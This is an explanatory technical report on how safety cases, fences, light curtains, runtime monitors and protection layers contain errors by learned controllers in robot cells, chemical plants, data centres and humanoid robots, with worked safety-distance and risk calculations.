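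The loss of the Nimrod fits Leveson's objection well, but it does not show whether the fault lies in the method or in how people use it. *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, from the MIT Energy Initiative, blames the use of safety cases for a culture of "paper safety", but Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft.

A safety case reviewer needs access to the raw results and the power to refuse approval, as well as independence. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review*. Even so, the review found that BAE Systems had deliberately not disclosed the scale of the hazard to the ministry, The Independent reported.

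Hawkins wants developers to start challenging the safety case much earlier, stopping after they add each layer of claims to look for reasons it might be wrong, before anyone is strongly committed to it. Independent reviewers would then examine the case, possibly several times during development. Hawkins argues that existing notations are adequate for this and that the process needs to improve.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed from CAE, includes defeaters in the safety case. Developers have to answer each one or openly accept the remaining doubt. They build the argument from five standard kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or making a vague claim precise, and justify the steps with side claims. They aim for a conclusion that no credible new information would overturn.

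This makes doubts visible, but it can't ensure that developers think of the right ones. The castings cell's integrator might list a dirty camera lens, which is easy to answer, but omit the possibility that workers who are behind schedule will clear jams without locking off the power. Chen and colleagues say that Assurance 2.0 still lacks a standard way to check that an argument is complete, and that confirmation bias remains a problem.

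Putting a number on confidence in a safety case does not clearly help. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) found little evidence that any proposed technique would give practitioners trustworthy results. Supporters of these techniques usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

### Do safety cases improve safety?

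There is little direct evidence for the value of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it "poor" in *Safety Cases*, a notable judgement from researchers at York, where much of the method originated. The main review they found relied on interviews and on publications that included very little systematic research. Reports of successful projects were mostly detailed anecdotes, and the British offshore survey recorded only opinions.

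Better evidence would be hard to collect. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few would pay to develop the same machine both with and without a safety case. Comparing accident rates before and after a new regime is also unreliable, because equipment and management often change at the same time.

Habli and colleagues argue for comparing safety cases with other uses of the same money and effort, such as following detailed standards. Following standards is probably the better choice for a light curtain, but the standards for learned people detectors are still unfinished, so a manufacturer that rejects the safety case has no proven alternative.

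## Can barriers, sensors and software limits contain a learned controller's errors?

Three of the four claims in the castings cell's safety case do not depend on the network. The most important one, that the arm stops before a worker can reach it, rests on a containment argument with four premises:

1. The robot can hurt only people within its reach.
2. The safety channel detects anyone who comes within reach.
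3. The safety channel stops the robot before it touches them.
4. The safety channel works whatever the learned controller does.

When a robot works behind a fence and a light curtain, engineers can check most of the argument that these safeguards contain its errors by measuring times and distances. The argument is harder to check when people and robots share a space, and it does not cover some hazards.

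### Fences and light curtains

A fence keeps people out of reach without having to detect them, so it has no response time and no software. But workers have to bring bins into the castings cell, and the light curtain at the opening must stand far enough from the arm. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, gives the minimum distance:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the time the robot takes to stop after the person breaks a beam. *C* allows for how far a hand can pass between the beams before it breaks one. For a curtain that detects objects at least 30 mm wide, *C* is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm.

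Suppose *T* is 0.3 seconds. The designer first sets *K* at 2,000 mm a second, the speed of a reaching hand, which gives 728 mm. If the result is over 500 mm, the designer may use a walking speed of 1,600 mm a second instead, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

*S* = 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 mm

The curtain must therefore stand at least 608 mm from the nearest point the arm can reach. The 2024 edition of the standard renames *C* and adds an allowance for problems such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

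An error in *T* makes the distance wrong. Pilz says that designers who measure *T* should use the highest of ten results. If a heavier gripper lengthens the stop to 0.4 seconds, the minimum distance becomes 768 mm and the existing curtain is 160 mm too close. *T* is harder to establish for a learned controller. A programmed arm repeats its path, so the integrator can measure the stop at the worst point, but a network may move the arm at full reach along an untested path. The integrator therefore has to measure at the highest speed, load and reach that the hardware or a safety-rated limit allows, so that the stopping distance doesn't depend on the network's output.

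The formula also covers only people who walk or reach. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current standard, excludes running, jumping and falling. A worker who runs through the curtain at 3 metres a second covers the remaining 480 mm in 0.16 seconds, 0.14 seconds before the arm stops.

A light curtain detects someone crossing it, but not someone already inside. A gap of 608 mm is wide enough to stand in. Where a whole person can fit, ISO requires extra measures to prevent a restart while someone is inside. Designers also have to place the reset button where nobody inside the safeguarded space can reach it.

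### Sharing the space

Factories that want to do without a fence mainly use two methods. In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor tracks how close people are, and the robot slows or stops to preserve a minimum distance. This distance changes with the robot's speed:

*S* = *v*h(*t*r + *t*s) + *v*r*t*r + *b* + *C* + *z*

Here *v*h is the person's speed and *v*r the robot's. The sensor and controls take *t*r to react, and the robot then takes *t*s to stop, travelling a braking distance *b*. *C* again allows for undetected intrusion, and *z* for errors in locating the person and the robot.

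Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, has published values for its own robot. It used 2 metres a second for the person's speed, 0.1 seconds to react and 0.01 seconds to stop. Its values for the last three terms add up to 0.266 metres. At a robot speed of 0.5 metres a second, the distance is about 0.54 metres. But 0.01 seconds is a very short stopping time, since an arm moving at that speed would have to brake at about five times the acceleration of gravity. If the arm took 0.3 seconds to stop, the distance would grow by at least 0.58 metres, more than doubling.

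The other method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure anyone. Safety therefore depends on how much force and pressure the human body can tolerate, rather than on the robot stopping in time. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how to test this. A technician places a measuring device in the robot's path, with a spring and padding that imitate a part of the body, and records the force and pressure when the robot hits it. Both must stay under the limits for that body part. *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (Zimmermann, 2024) reports that the limits are based on the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, so a permitted contact can still hurt.

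A robot's safe speed depends partly on the shape of its tool. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review of the limits, finds that the allowable speed rises in proportion to the contact area, so a gripper that touches the skin with a quarter of the area may move only a quarter as fast. The review also points to newer impact experiments that could allow statistical limits for each part of the body to replace the present worst-case ones. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts the limits for each body region in an informative annex (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

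Two of DGUV's rules are awkward for learned controllers. The first requires new measurements after a program change, because a different path can produce a different collision. A network may choose a slightly different path on every cycle, so the technician would have to measure the worst contact the arm could make. Under the second, the technician may rely only on limits that are themselves safety functions, which excludes a speed cap in the network's own software. DGUV wants these safety functions to meet performance level d with a Category 3 architecture.

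DGUV also considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this method, because their inertia normally pushes the force and pressure over the limits. An arm that swings heavy castings will therefore need a fence, even if its learned controller is very good. DGUV wants people's heads and necks kept out of the robot's working area.

### Software limits on a learned motion

A light curtain can only stop the arm. Engineers would often prefer to correct a bad command and let the robot carry on, and the best-known pattern for this is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts and works in a loop:

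1. The untrusted controller, here the learned one, proposes a command.
2. A monitor checks whether the command would take the robot somewhere the backup could not recover from.
3. If not, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise a simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, takes over.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while recovery is still possible. Engineers therefore calculate the set of positions and speeds from which the backup is certain to bring the robot back to safety. If they can prove this only for a small set, the monitor will often interrupt the learned controller even when nothing is wrong. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to enlarge the set by choosing between several backups as conditions change. Their design kept a mobile robot safe when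 they injected faults and when a network trained to imitate another controller was driving.

A control barrier function adjusts the command instead of handing over to a backup. The engineer defines a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The software then permits only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary *h* is large, so the robot may approach quickly. As *h* shrinks, so does the permitted speed, and at *h* = 0 the robot may not move any closer.

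Suppose the gripper moves straight towards a post, and *h* is the distance left in metres. If α is 5 per second, the gripper may approach at no more than 5*h* metres a second. The limit is 1 metre a second at 0.2 metres, and 0.1 metres a second at 0.02 metres. If the network commands 1 metre a second at 0.1 metres, the software cuts the speed to 0.5 metres a second.

This assumes that the gripper changes speed instantly. If the arm can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, so a gripper moving at that speed 0.2 metres from the post will hit it, even though the limit allows that speed. The engineer could reduce α to 2. For an arm with a top speed of 1 metre per second, the limit would then never require harder braking than the arm can deliver. A real design would also have to allow for delays.

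The inequality therefore guarantees safety only if the model of the robot and *h* are both correct. Some researchers train a network to supply *h*, or use a function that nobody has verified. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that shielding a robot with an unverified barrier function does not guarantee correctness. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can also make commands chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

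*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because design work, testing and verification cannot ensure that a learned system encounters only situations its developers anticipated. This justifies adding a software limit, but not removing the light curtain. A monitor can be part of the safety channel only if the monitor, the backup and the computer they run on all reach the required performance level. If the monitor and backup share a computer with the learned controller, one crash could disable all three.

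### A supervisor for learned motions

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, October 2026) gives an unusually complete example. A robot learns a motion from human demonstrations, and a supervisor checks each command in a way that doesn't depend on how the robot learned the motion.

Before the task, software divides the robot's possible positions and velocities into small cells. For each cell and each possible acceleration, it computes every cell the robot could reach under a stated amount of disturbance. It then identifies the cells from which some sequence of accelerations is sure to reach the goal without a collision, and stores the safe accelerations in a table. During the task, the supervisor predicts where the learned motion's next command would lead. If every possible result lies in a safe cell, the command goes through. Otherwise, the supervisor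 picks the acceleration from the table that best preserves the learned motion.

Kumar and colleagues compared this with a filter based on control barrier functions in 300 simulated trials, most with obstacles, pushes or both.

| Result | Supervisor | Barrier-function filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a violation | 95.7% | 65.7% |
| Collided | 0% | 18% |
| Exceeded the acceleration limit | 0% | 43.3% |

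The filter's poor result is weak evidence against barrier functions in general. Kumar and colleagues kept the tuning from the filter's original paper. They also let the filter relax its safety constraint when no command could satisfy every constraint, which removes the safety guarantee when it is needed.

The supervisor's guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the stated bounds and the obstacle map matches the real surroundings. The safety margin must also cover the tool, because the method tracks only one point at the end of the arm. The method does not account for individual joint limits, which the robot occasionally exceeded. When obstacles move, a server recalculates the safe cells during the task, and if it finds no solution, the uncertified command may still go to the motors.

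The team also ran the method on a real arm, which recovered when someone pushed it and steered around a moving obstacle. But the obstacle was virtual, so no sensor had to detect it. The software requested an update every 0.4 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.64 metres in that time. The experiment supports the claim that software can keep a learned motion within limits, but it did not test whether the robot would detect a worker.

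### Neuromeka's trial without a fence

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* reports a test with real workers. Neuromeka installed two robot arms, one with a gripper and the other with a soldering iron, on an electric motor production line at its factory in Pohang. For each motor, the robot had to push three flexible cables into holes with 0.3 to 0.6 mm to spare and solder them, a job skilled workers had done by hand. Training each task took less than 20 minutes of demonstrations.

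The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, excluding three pauses, one for a jam in the solder feeder and two because the operator forgot to load cables. Not counting stops and slowdowns for people, a motor took 159 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for an experienced worker. Of the 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, 322 succeeded.

In both failures, the cable caught on the edge of the hole, bent and then snapped in, which made it vibrate. It was fully inserted for an instant, so the network that detects success ended the step too early. The cable settled halfway out and later came loose. An operator found both faults during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds. Neuromeka later changed the software so that the success signal has to last for half a second.

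A laser scanner at one corner of the unfenced workstation measured the surroundings in three dimensions, and a neural network estimated ten times a second which parts of the space were occupied. If the network detected anything in the stop zone around the arms, the robot stopped. If it detected something only in an outer zone, which extended 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed. The robot could also stop when it detected a collision.

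Neuromeka calls the monitor a research prototype and says that certification would require more rigorous validation. The monitor was trained on simulations in which moving boxes stood in for people, and on less than eight minutes of real recordings made with nobody present. The robot stopped only if more than 0.1% of the stop zone appeared occupied. Given the published dimensions, that is about nine cubes with 5 cm sides, so a hand at the edge of the zone might not have stopped the robot. Workers came to load or unload every 12 to 15 minutes, or roughly 20 to 26 times during the trial. Even a perfect record over so few visits would be weak evidence of how often the monitor misses someone.

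Neuromeka also calculated the effect of a collision in the outer zone, where the arms keep moving. The faster arm carried at most 0.295 joules of energy, compared with limits of 0.49 for a hand, 1.60 for the chest and 0.11 for the face. A blow to the face would have been 2.7 times over the limit. Neuromeka considers such a blow unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, but DGUV lists leaning over to watch the work among the situations that designers should expect. Slowing the arms to 43% of normal speed instead of 70% would have reduced the energy to about the limit for the face. The calculation also assumes a blunt impact on someone who is free to recoil, so it doesn't cover contact with the hot tip of a soldering iron or a hand trapped against the table.

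The monitor that replaces a fence can itself be certified. In the press release *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), Mantis Robotics announces that a testing company certified its fenceless arm, which detects nearby objects and has all its safety functions at level d. The certificate covers only the arm, not a finished application.

### Task failures and dangerous failures

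Two failures in 5 hours 10 minutes are about 0.4 an hour. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a limit nearly 400,000 times lower. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison does not mean that Neuromeka's robot was 400,000 times too dangerous.

The rate of badly inserted cables measures quality, while the PFHD (probability of dangerous failure per hour) covers only the safety function. A cell can have both rates at once. If a certified light curtain protects the workers, the robot could drop every second cable without changing the curtain's PFHD. A robot that never drops a cable could still have a dangerously unreliable stop, and a five-hour trial would almost certainly not reveal it.

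Task failures can still bring people within the robot's reach, as jams do in the castings cell. At 0.4 failures an hour, a robot running 4,000 hours a year would need about 1,500 repairs. In the trial, the operator made these repairs during inspection, but if each one required reaching into the cell, the stop would have to work 1,500 more times a year.

### What escapes containment

**Thrown and dropped workpieces** can injure someone whom the robot cannot reach. ISO 13855 explicitly excludes ejected material and falling loads. Suppose the arm in the castings cell loses its grip while swinging towards the opening, and the casting leaves at 2 metres a second from a height of 1.5 metres. It lands about 1.1 metres away, well beyond a light curtain at 608 mm. The curtain may detect the casting and stop the arm, but the casting is already in the air. The fence does not stop it either, because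 the opening has no panel. The integrator has to limit the arm's speed near the opening, change its direction of swing or add a solid door.

**Hazardous tools.** Stopping a robot removes the danger from its movement, but a soldering iron stays hot and a blade stays sharp after the power is off. Force limits give little protection from either.

Most fatal accidents happen during maintenance, when the worker is already past the light curtain and protection depends on locking off the power. A learned controller may make it more tempting to skip this step, because an arm that has found no casting it can grasp can look switched off. If someone has reset the safety channel, the arm may move as soon as the worker disturbs the pile and the camera shows a casting the arm can grasp.

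**Shared faults.** Common-cause failures affect detectors as well as wiring. Suppose each of two detectors misses one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million times. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as dark clothing, both miss the same person about once in 10,000 times. *GURU* reports that the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or types of sensor for learned components. Neuromeka's robot partly did this by using cameras for the task and a laser scanner for safety.

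Workers and managers also defeat guards, usually to save time. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a designer can't simply blame the user. Neuromeka compared safety methods by replaying sensor data from the production of ten motors. A conventional rule, which stops the robot when anything comes within 0.2 metres of the table, lengthened production by an estimated 23%, compared with 9% for the neural monitor. A factory facing the longer delay has a strong reason to shrink the zone or bypass the sensor. Weakening that incentive is the best safety argument for a learned monitor, provided that the monitor doesn't avoid false alarms by missing people.

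Checking whether a monitor catches a controller's errors requires separate counts of false alarms and missed detections. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a road vehicle's monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed detections. A log that records only "four errors" would be equally consistent with four missed hazards. The paper shows that analysts using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

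A monitor's errors can also be hard to identify afterwards. If the monitor stops the robot, nobody sees whether the robot would have hit someone. If it misses a person who then steps back unharmed, its own log looks like that of an ordinary cycle. An integrator could test a learned people detector in the castings cell by still relying on the light curtain to stop the robot and comparing the two records, since the curtain would register every entry that the detector missed.

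## How are learned controllers introduced in process plants?

In a chemical plant, the danger comes from the equipment's contents, such as flammable liquid under pressure. A fence cannot contain a fire or a gas cloud, so engineers protect the process with several independent safeguards. Companies that have introduced learned controllers report keeping these safeguards and proceeding in stages, typically running the controller in a simulator first, then having it advise operators, and then letting it control the valves directly.

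### Layers of protection

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points, often using steam for heat. Suppose a control fault opens the steam valve too far and the pressure in the column rises. The basic process control system, which normally adjusts the valves, caused the problem, so other layers must correct it. An alarm prompts an operator to cut the steam by hand. If the pressure keeps rising, the safety instrumented system, or trip system, uses its own sensor and logic to shut a separate steam valve. As a last resort, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and sends vapour to a flare.

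The process industry's standard for trip systems is IEC 61511, published in Britain as BSI's *Functional safety* (2017). Engineers often use layer of protection analysis to decide how reliable a trip has to be. They multiply the frequency of the first fault by each layer's chance of failing when needed. The figures below are invented.

| Event or layer | Frequency or chance of failure |
|---|---|
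| Control fault opens the steam valve | Once in 10 years |
| Alarm and operator fail | 1 in 10 |
| Trip system fails | 1 in 100 |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 |
| Column ruptures | Once in a million years |

As with paired detectors, the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the trip rely on the same pressure sensor, and one control fault in ten comes from that sensor sticking at a low reading, the column would rupture about once in 10,000 years, 100 times the rate implied by the table.

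IEC 61511 also limits how much a designer may rely on the basic control system. The designer can't assume that it causes a dangerous fault less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the system also serves as a protection layer, the designer may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for it, according to the consultancy Kenexis. In its podcast on the standard, Kenexis also warns that a standby controller does not count as redundancy. Because the rules already allow for failures of the basic control system, it is a reasonable place to try a learned controller.

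### Three roles for a learned controller

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, distinguishes three ways of using AI. The AI can suggest target values, such as a temperature, to an operator; it can enter the targets itself and leave a conventional control loop to move the valve; or it can set the valve directly. Only the third replaces the conventional loop, but none requires a change to the trip system.

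Even an advisory system can affect safety. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design in which AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, while a conventional logic unit runs the emergency shutdown. The paper argues that faults in the AI's monitoring therefore do not affect overall safety. Such faults do not affect the shutdown system, but a misleading prediction could still delay an operator, who is also a layer of protection.

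Direct control usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Errors on a live column are unacceptable, so the software must be trained on a simulator. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that detailed chemical models are often too slow to generate the large amounts of data this training requires. The paper therefore uses reinforcement learning to improve an existing operating recipe, and tests the method on a simulated polymerisation reactor.

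### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented case is a column that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR used to own the plant, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Two valves had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation could not do this when rain or snow suddenly changed the air temperature, so operators set the valves by hand.

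Yokogawa and JSR began the project in August 2020. They built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. They checked the controller against past operating data, including what it did when problems occurred, and against live data. Experienced operators judged whether its instructions made sense. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators entered the controller's valve settings by hand before it received direct control. This tests the controller on the real process while a person can still refuse each command.

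From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller set both valves itself for 840 hours. The existing interlocks, which block dangerous control actions, remained active, and the companies had planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned. Yokogawa reports that the products met their specifications and that people had to do little more than monitor the column. Plant staff say that the current model keeps the level within 5% of its target.

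The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports that maintaining the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the same controller stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. The later account says a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. If both refer to the same shutdown, the controller used for most of the following year differed from the one tested in the 35-day trial.

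During the 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar move is an improvement or an error. A manual override is a weaker safeguard if operators feel they need permission to use it.

The plant's staff say they can always stop the AI and return to normal operation, but for these two valves normal operation meant manual control, which conventional automation had failed to replace. A Simplex design would hand over to a verified automatic backup, whereas the backup here is a person who may get less practice every year. The staff also say that a human cannot operate both valves at once.

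### From advice to direct control in Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind similarly introduced a system that recommended settings for the fans, pumps and chillers that cool Google's servers. Data-centre managers decided whether to apply the recommendations. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40% at this stage.

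Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that data centre operators asked for more automation because applying an earlier AI system's recommendations took too much effort. The new system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software selects the combination that uses the least energy within the safety constraints. It makes 288 decisions a day, more than a manager could examine carefully.

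Several limits replace the manager's approval. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against constraints the operators wrote. A conventional control system at the data centre then checks the commands against its own constraints before applying them. Unlike the column in Yokkaichi, the data centre has an automatic fallback, which moves control to a neutral state if the AI violates a constraint. Operators can also return to conventional rules at any time.

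Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller savings. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. They attribute this to more training data, and they planned to widen the limits later. The 30% can't be compared directly with the earlier 40%, because the operating limits differed and the baselines may have too.

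The data-centre system is good evidence that a company can move in stages from taking a controller's advice to giving it direct control. It is weaker evidence about chemical plants, because a cooling failure would mainly threaten equipment and service, while a failure at a butadiene column could cause an explosion.

### Larger plants

Plants have since used learned controllers on larger processes. At the ENEOS refinery in Kawasaki, Japan, an AI system has run a crude oil distillation unit continuously since January 2024. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) says the system controls 24 key factors by adjusting 13 valves at once, and that the unit has 930 sensors to monitor. ENEOS and Preferred Networks had started with a butadiene extraction unit a year earlier, as Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based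 Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) reports. The companies say both units run more efficiently than under manual control.

Yokogawa (2025) announced a deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers work together to remove acid gases. Acid gas removal units wash natural gas with an amine solution that absorbs the acid gases, then heat the solution with steam to reuse it. Yokogawa trained and evaluated the controllers on a simulator, then introduced them section by section in three phases. The plant's interlocks stayed intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%, but a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

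Yokogawa has made learned control a standard feature of its main control system, CENTUM, with version R7.02, on sale from 19 November 2026 (Yokogawa's Japanese announcement of CENTUM R7.02, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the learned controller runs as a block inside the field controller that also runs the ordinary loops. This makes it easier to install and supervise. However, a fault in that field controller could disable both the AI and its conventional fallback, so the separate trip system is at least as important as before.

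Other suppliers are more cautious about direct control. According to Automation World's *ABB Launches Automation Extended to Modernize Legacy DCS*, ABB lets customers run AI decision support in a separate digital environment that is connected to the control layer but cannot disrupt it. Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026) describes AI agents that help engineers with simulation and refinery planning but do not operate valves.

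All the performance figures above come from the companies that built or run the systems, and the press reports repeat them. Outside firms checked two "world first" claims, neither of which concerns safety. IoT Analytics reviewed public sources for Yokogawa in 2023, and Globe-ing supported the claim about the crude oil unit. A useful independent assessment would count alarms, trips and times operators switched off the AI, and compare them with a comparable period under the old controls. Yokogawa's announcements about Yokkaichi and Fadhili give none of these counts.

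### Shutdowns, repeated trips and thin margins

A robot arm can stop many times a day with little disruption, but stopping a chemical plant is difficult and can be dangerous. After an emergency shutdown, or trip, a distillation column still contains hot, flammable liquid, and other units may have to send their output to a flare. Restarting takes the equipment through unusual temperatures, pressures and liquid levels, with more manual work than in steady production. In March 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery after operators overfilled a distillation column while restarting it following maintenance. An unnecessary trip can therefore create a new hazard and cause days of lost production.

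Frequent trips also use up the protection that the layers provide. A trip valve may seize without anyone noticing, which is why HSE calls for periodic tests to reveal hidden faults. If a valve seizes on average once in 50 years and the plant tests it every year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average. The chance of finding the valve seized when needed is then about

1/50 × 1/2 = 1 in 100,

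the figure in the table. The trip there has to act only once in 100 years, because a control fault occurs once in 10 years and the operator corrects nine out of ten. If a learned controller caused a demand on the trip every two years, the column would rupture about 50 times as often, once in 20,000 years, even though the trip and relief valve were as reliable as before.

Guidance reproduced in Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems* says that control system failures should not require the protective system to act more often than its designers anticipated. The designers therefore need to estimate how often the learned controller will fail. Neither 35 trouble-free days nor a trouble-free year can show that it fails only once in 10 years. A cautious designer could assume a much higher failure rate and strengthen the protective system to match.

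A controller can also reduce safety without crossing a limit. Yokogawa notes that conventional advanced control already allows plants to run closer to their performance limits because it reduces fluctuations. Rewarding a learned controller for output or energy savings also favors running near the limits, since the most profitable operating point is often at the edge of the permitted range.

Suppose the column's alarm is set at 9 bar and its trip at 10 bar. Operators usually keep the pressure at 7 bar, but a learned controller raises it to 8.8 bar to increase production. A cooling fault that adds 1.6 bar used to raise the pressure to 8.6 bar, which did not trigger the alarm. The same fault now raises it to 10.4 bar and trips the plant. The controller has stayed within every limit, but the plant has lost the margin that used to absorb small faults.

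The trip system can't correct this, because it acts only after the pressure reaches its threshold. Engineers can give the learned controller a narrower range that preserves the old margin, as Google did, and enforce it with conventional software. Before widening the range to save more energy, the company should recalculate how often the trip will act and how much time operators will have to respond to an alarm.

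## What if stopping the robot is itself dangerous?

A chemical plant is hard to shut down safely because of what remains inside it, and a two-legged robot because it falls over. A robot arm is fail-passive, meaning that it stays harmless once its power is removed, because its brakes hold it in place without electricity or software. A humanoid, which can weigh nearly 90 kg, has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, even when it is standing still. If someone cuts the power, "it can fall over and crush you", a functional safety engineer warns in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*.

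A humanoid's safe state is therefore usually a balanced standstill with the power on. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this departure from the standards' assumptions the "fail-passive gap". The gap weakens the containment argument, which requires the safety channel to work whatever the learned controller does. In the castings cell, the channel stops the robot with a power cut and brakes. A humanoid can have an equally good light curtain, but its stop depends on the software that keeps it upright. This software is often a network trained by trial and error in simulation, and if that network malfunctions, the stop may fail too.

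The stop categories don't fit well either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to category 1, which ends with the power off. But a robot that needs power to stay standing is closer to category 2, which is not allowed for an emergency stop.

### The Siemens feasibility study

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues described a work cell built around a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. The cell measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot walks between two workstations beside a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side.

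If someone interrupts a safety beam or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sends the robot a stop command by radio. The radio protocol checks and numbers every message. If no valid message arrives within 192 milliseconds, the robot stops on its own. After any stop, a person has to reset the system before the robot can move again.

Up to this point the equipment is conventional, and similar parts reach performance level e in the Siemens emergency-stop example. But the humanoid cell lacks that example's contactors, which cut the power to the motors. Instead, a program on the robot's computer receives the command and tells the walking controller to stand still. The computer isn't safety-rated and the walking controller is proprietary, so neither has an established PFHD. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim a performance level for the whole cell. Their main result is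 identifying the part that nobody can yet certify, from the robot's receipt of the command to its standstill.

The table shows how long each step takes.

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 |
| The safety input registers the signal | 4–10 |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 |
| The radio message arrives | 30–39 measured, 192 at the time limit |
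| The robot's computer handles the command | 5–20 |
| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, and the robot's own stop accounts for nearly 90% of this. This total uses the measured radio delay. If a message took the full 192 milliseconds allowed, the response would take about 1.27 seconds, which is a better worst-case figure.

The team also tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the wired connection and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and stayed balanced. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are statistically compatible with a fall in as many as one stop in five. The slowest trial also took slightly longer than 1.2 seconds, the sum of the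 radio time limit and the longest stop in the table, so one second may not be the longest the robot needs to stop.

The study leaves several measurements for later:

- how far the robot travels while stopping at different speeds;
- how often it stops unnecessarily, and how much working time this costs;
- how much radio interference the connection tolerates;
- the PFHD of the sensors and safety logic installed in this cell.

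Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several situations, such as a person entering while the robot walks or handles the cube, but they report outcomes only for lost communication.

### How far away must the light curtain be?

The formula that put the castings cell's light curtain at 608 mm gives a much larger distance here. With a response time of 1.1 seconds and a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, the minimum is

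*S* = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 mm,

or about 1.9 metres. At 1.27 seconds it is about 2.2 metres.

The cell is only 1.5 metres across at its narrowest. If the curtain runs along a long side, the robot would be too close to it even when against the opposite side. If the curtain is at a short end, the robot would have to stay within the 1.1 metres farthest from it.

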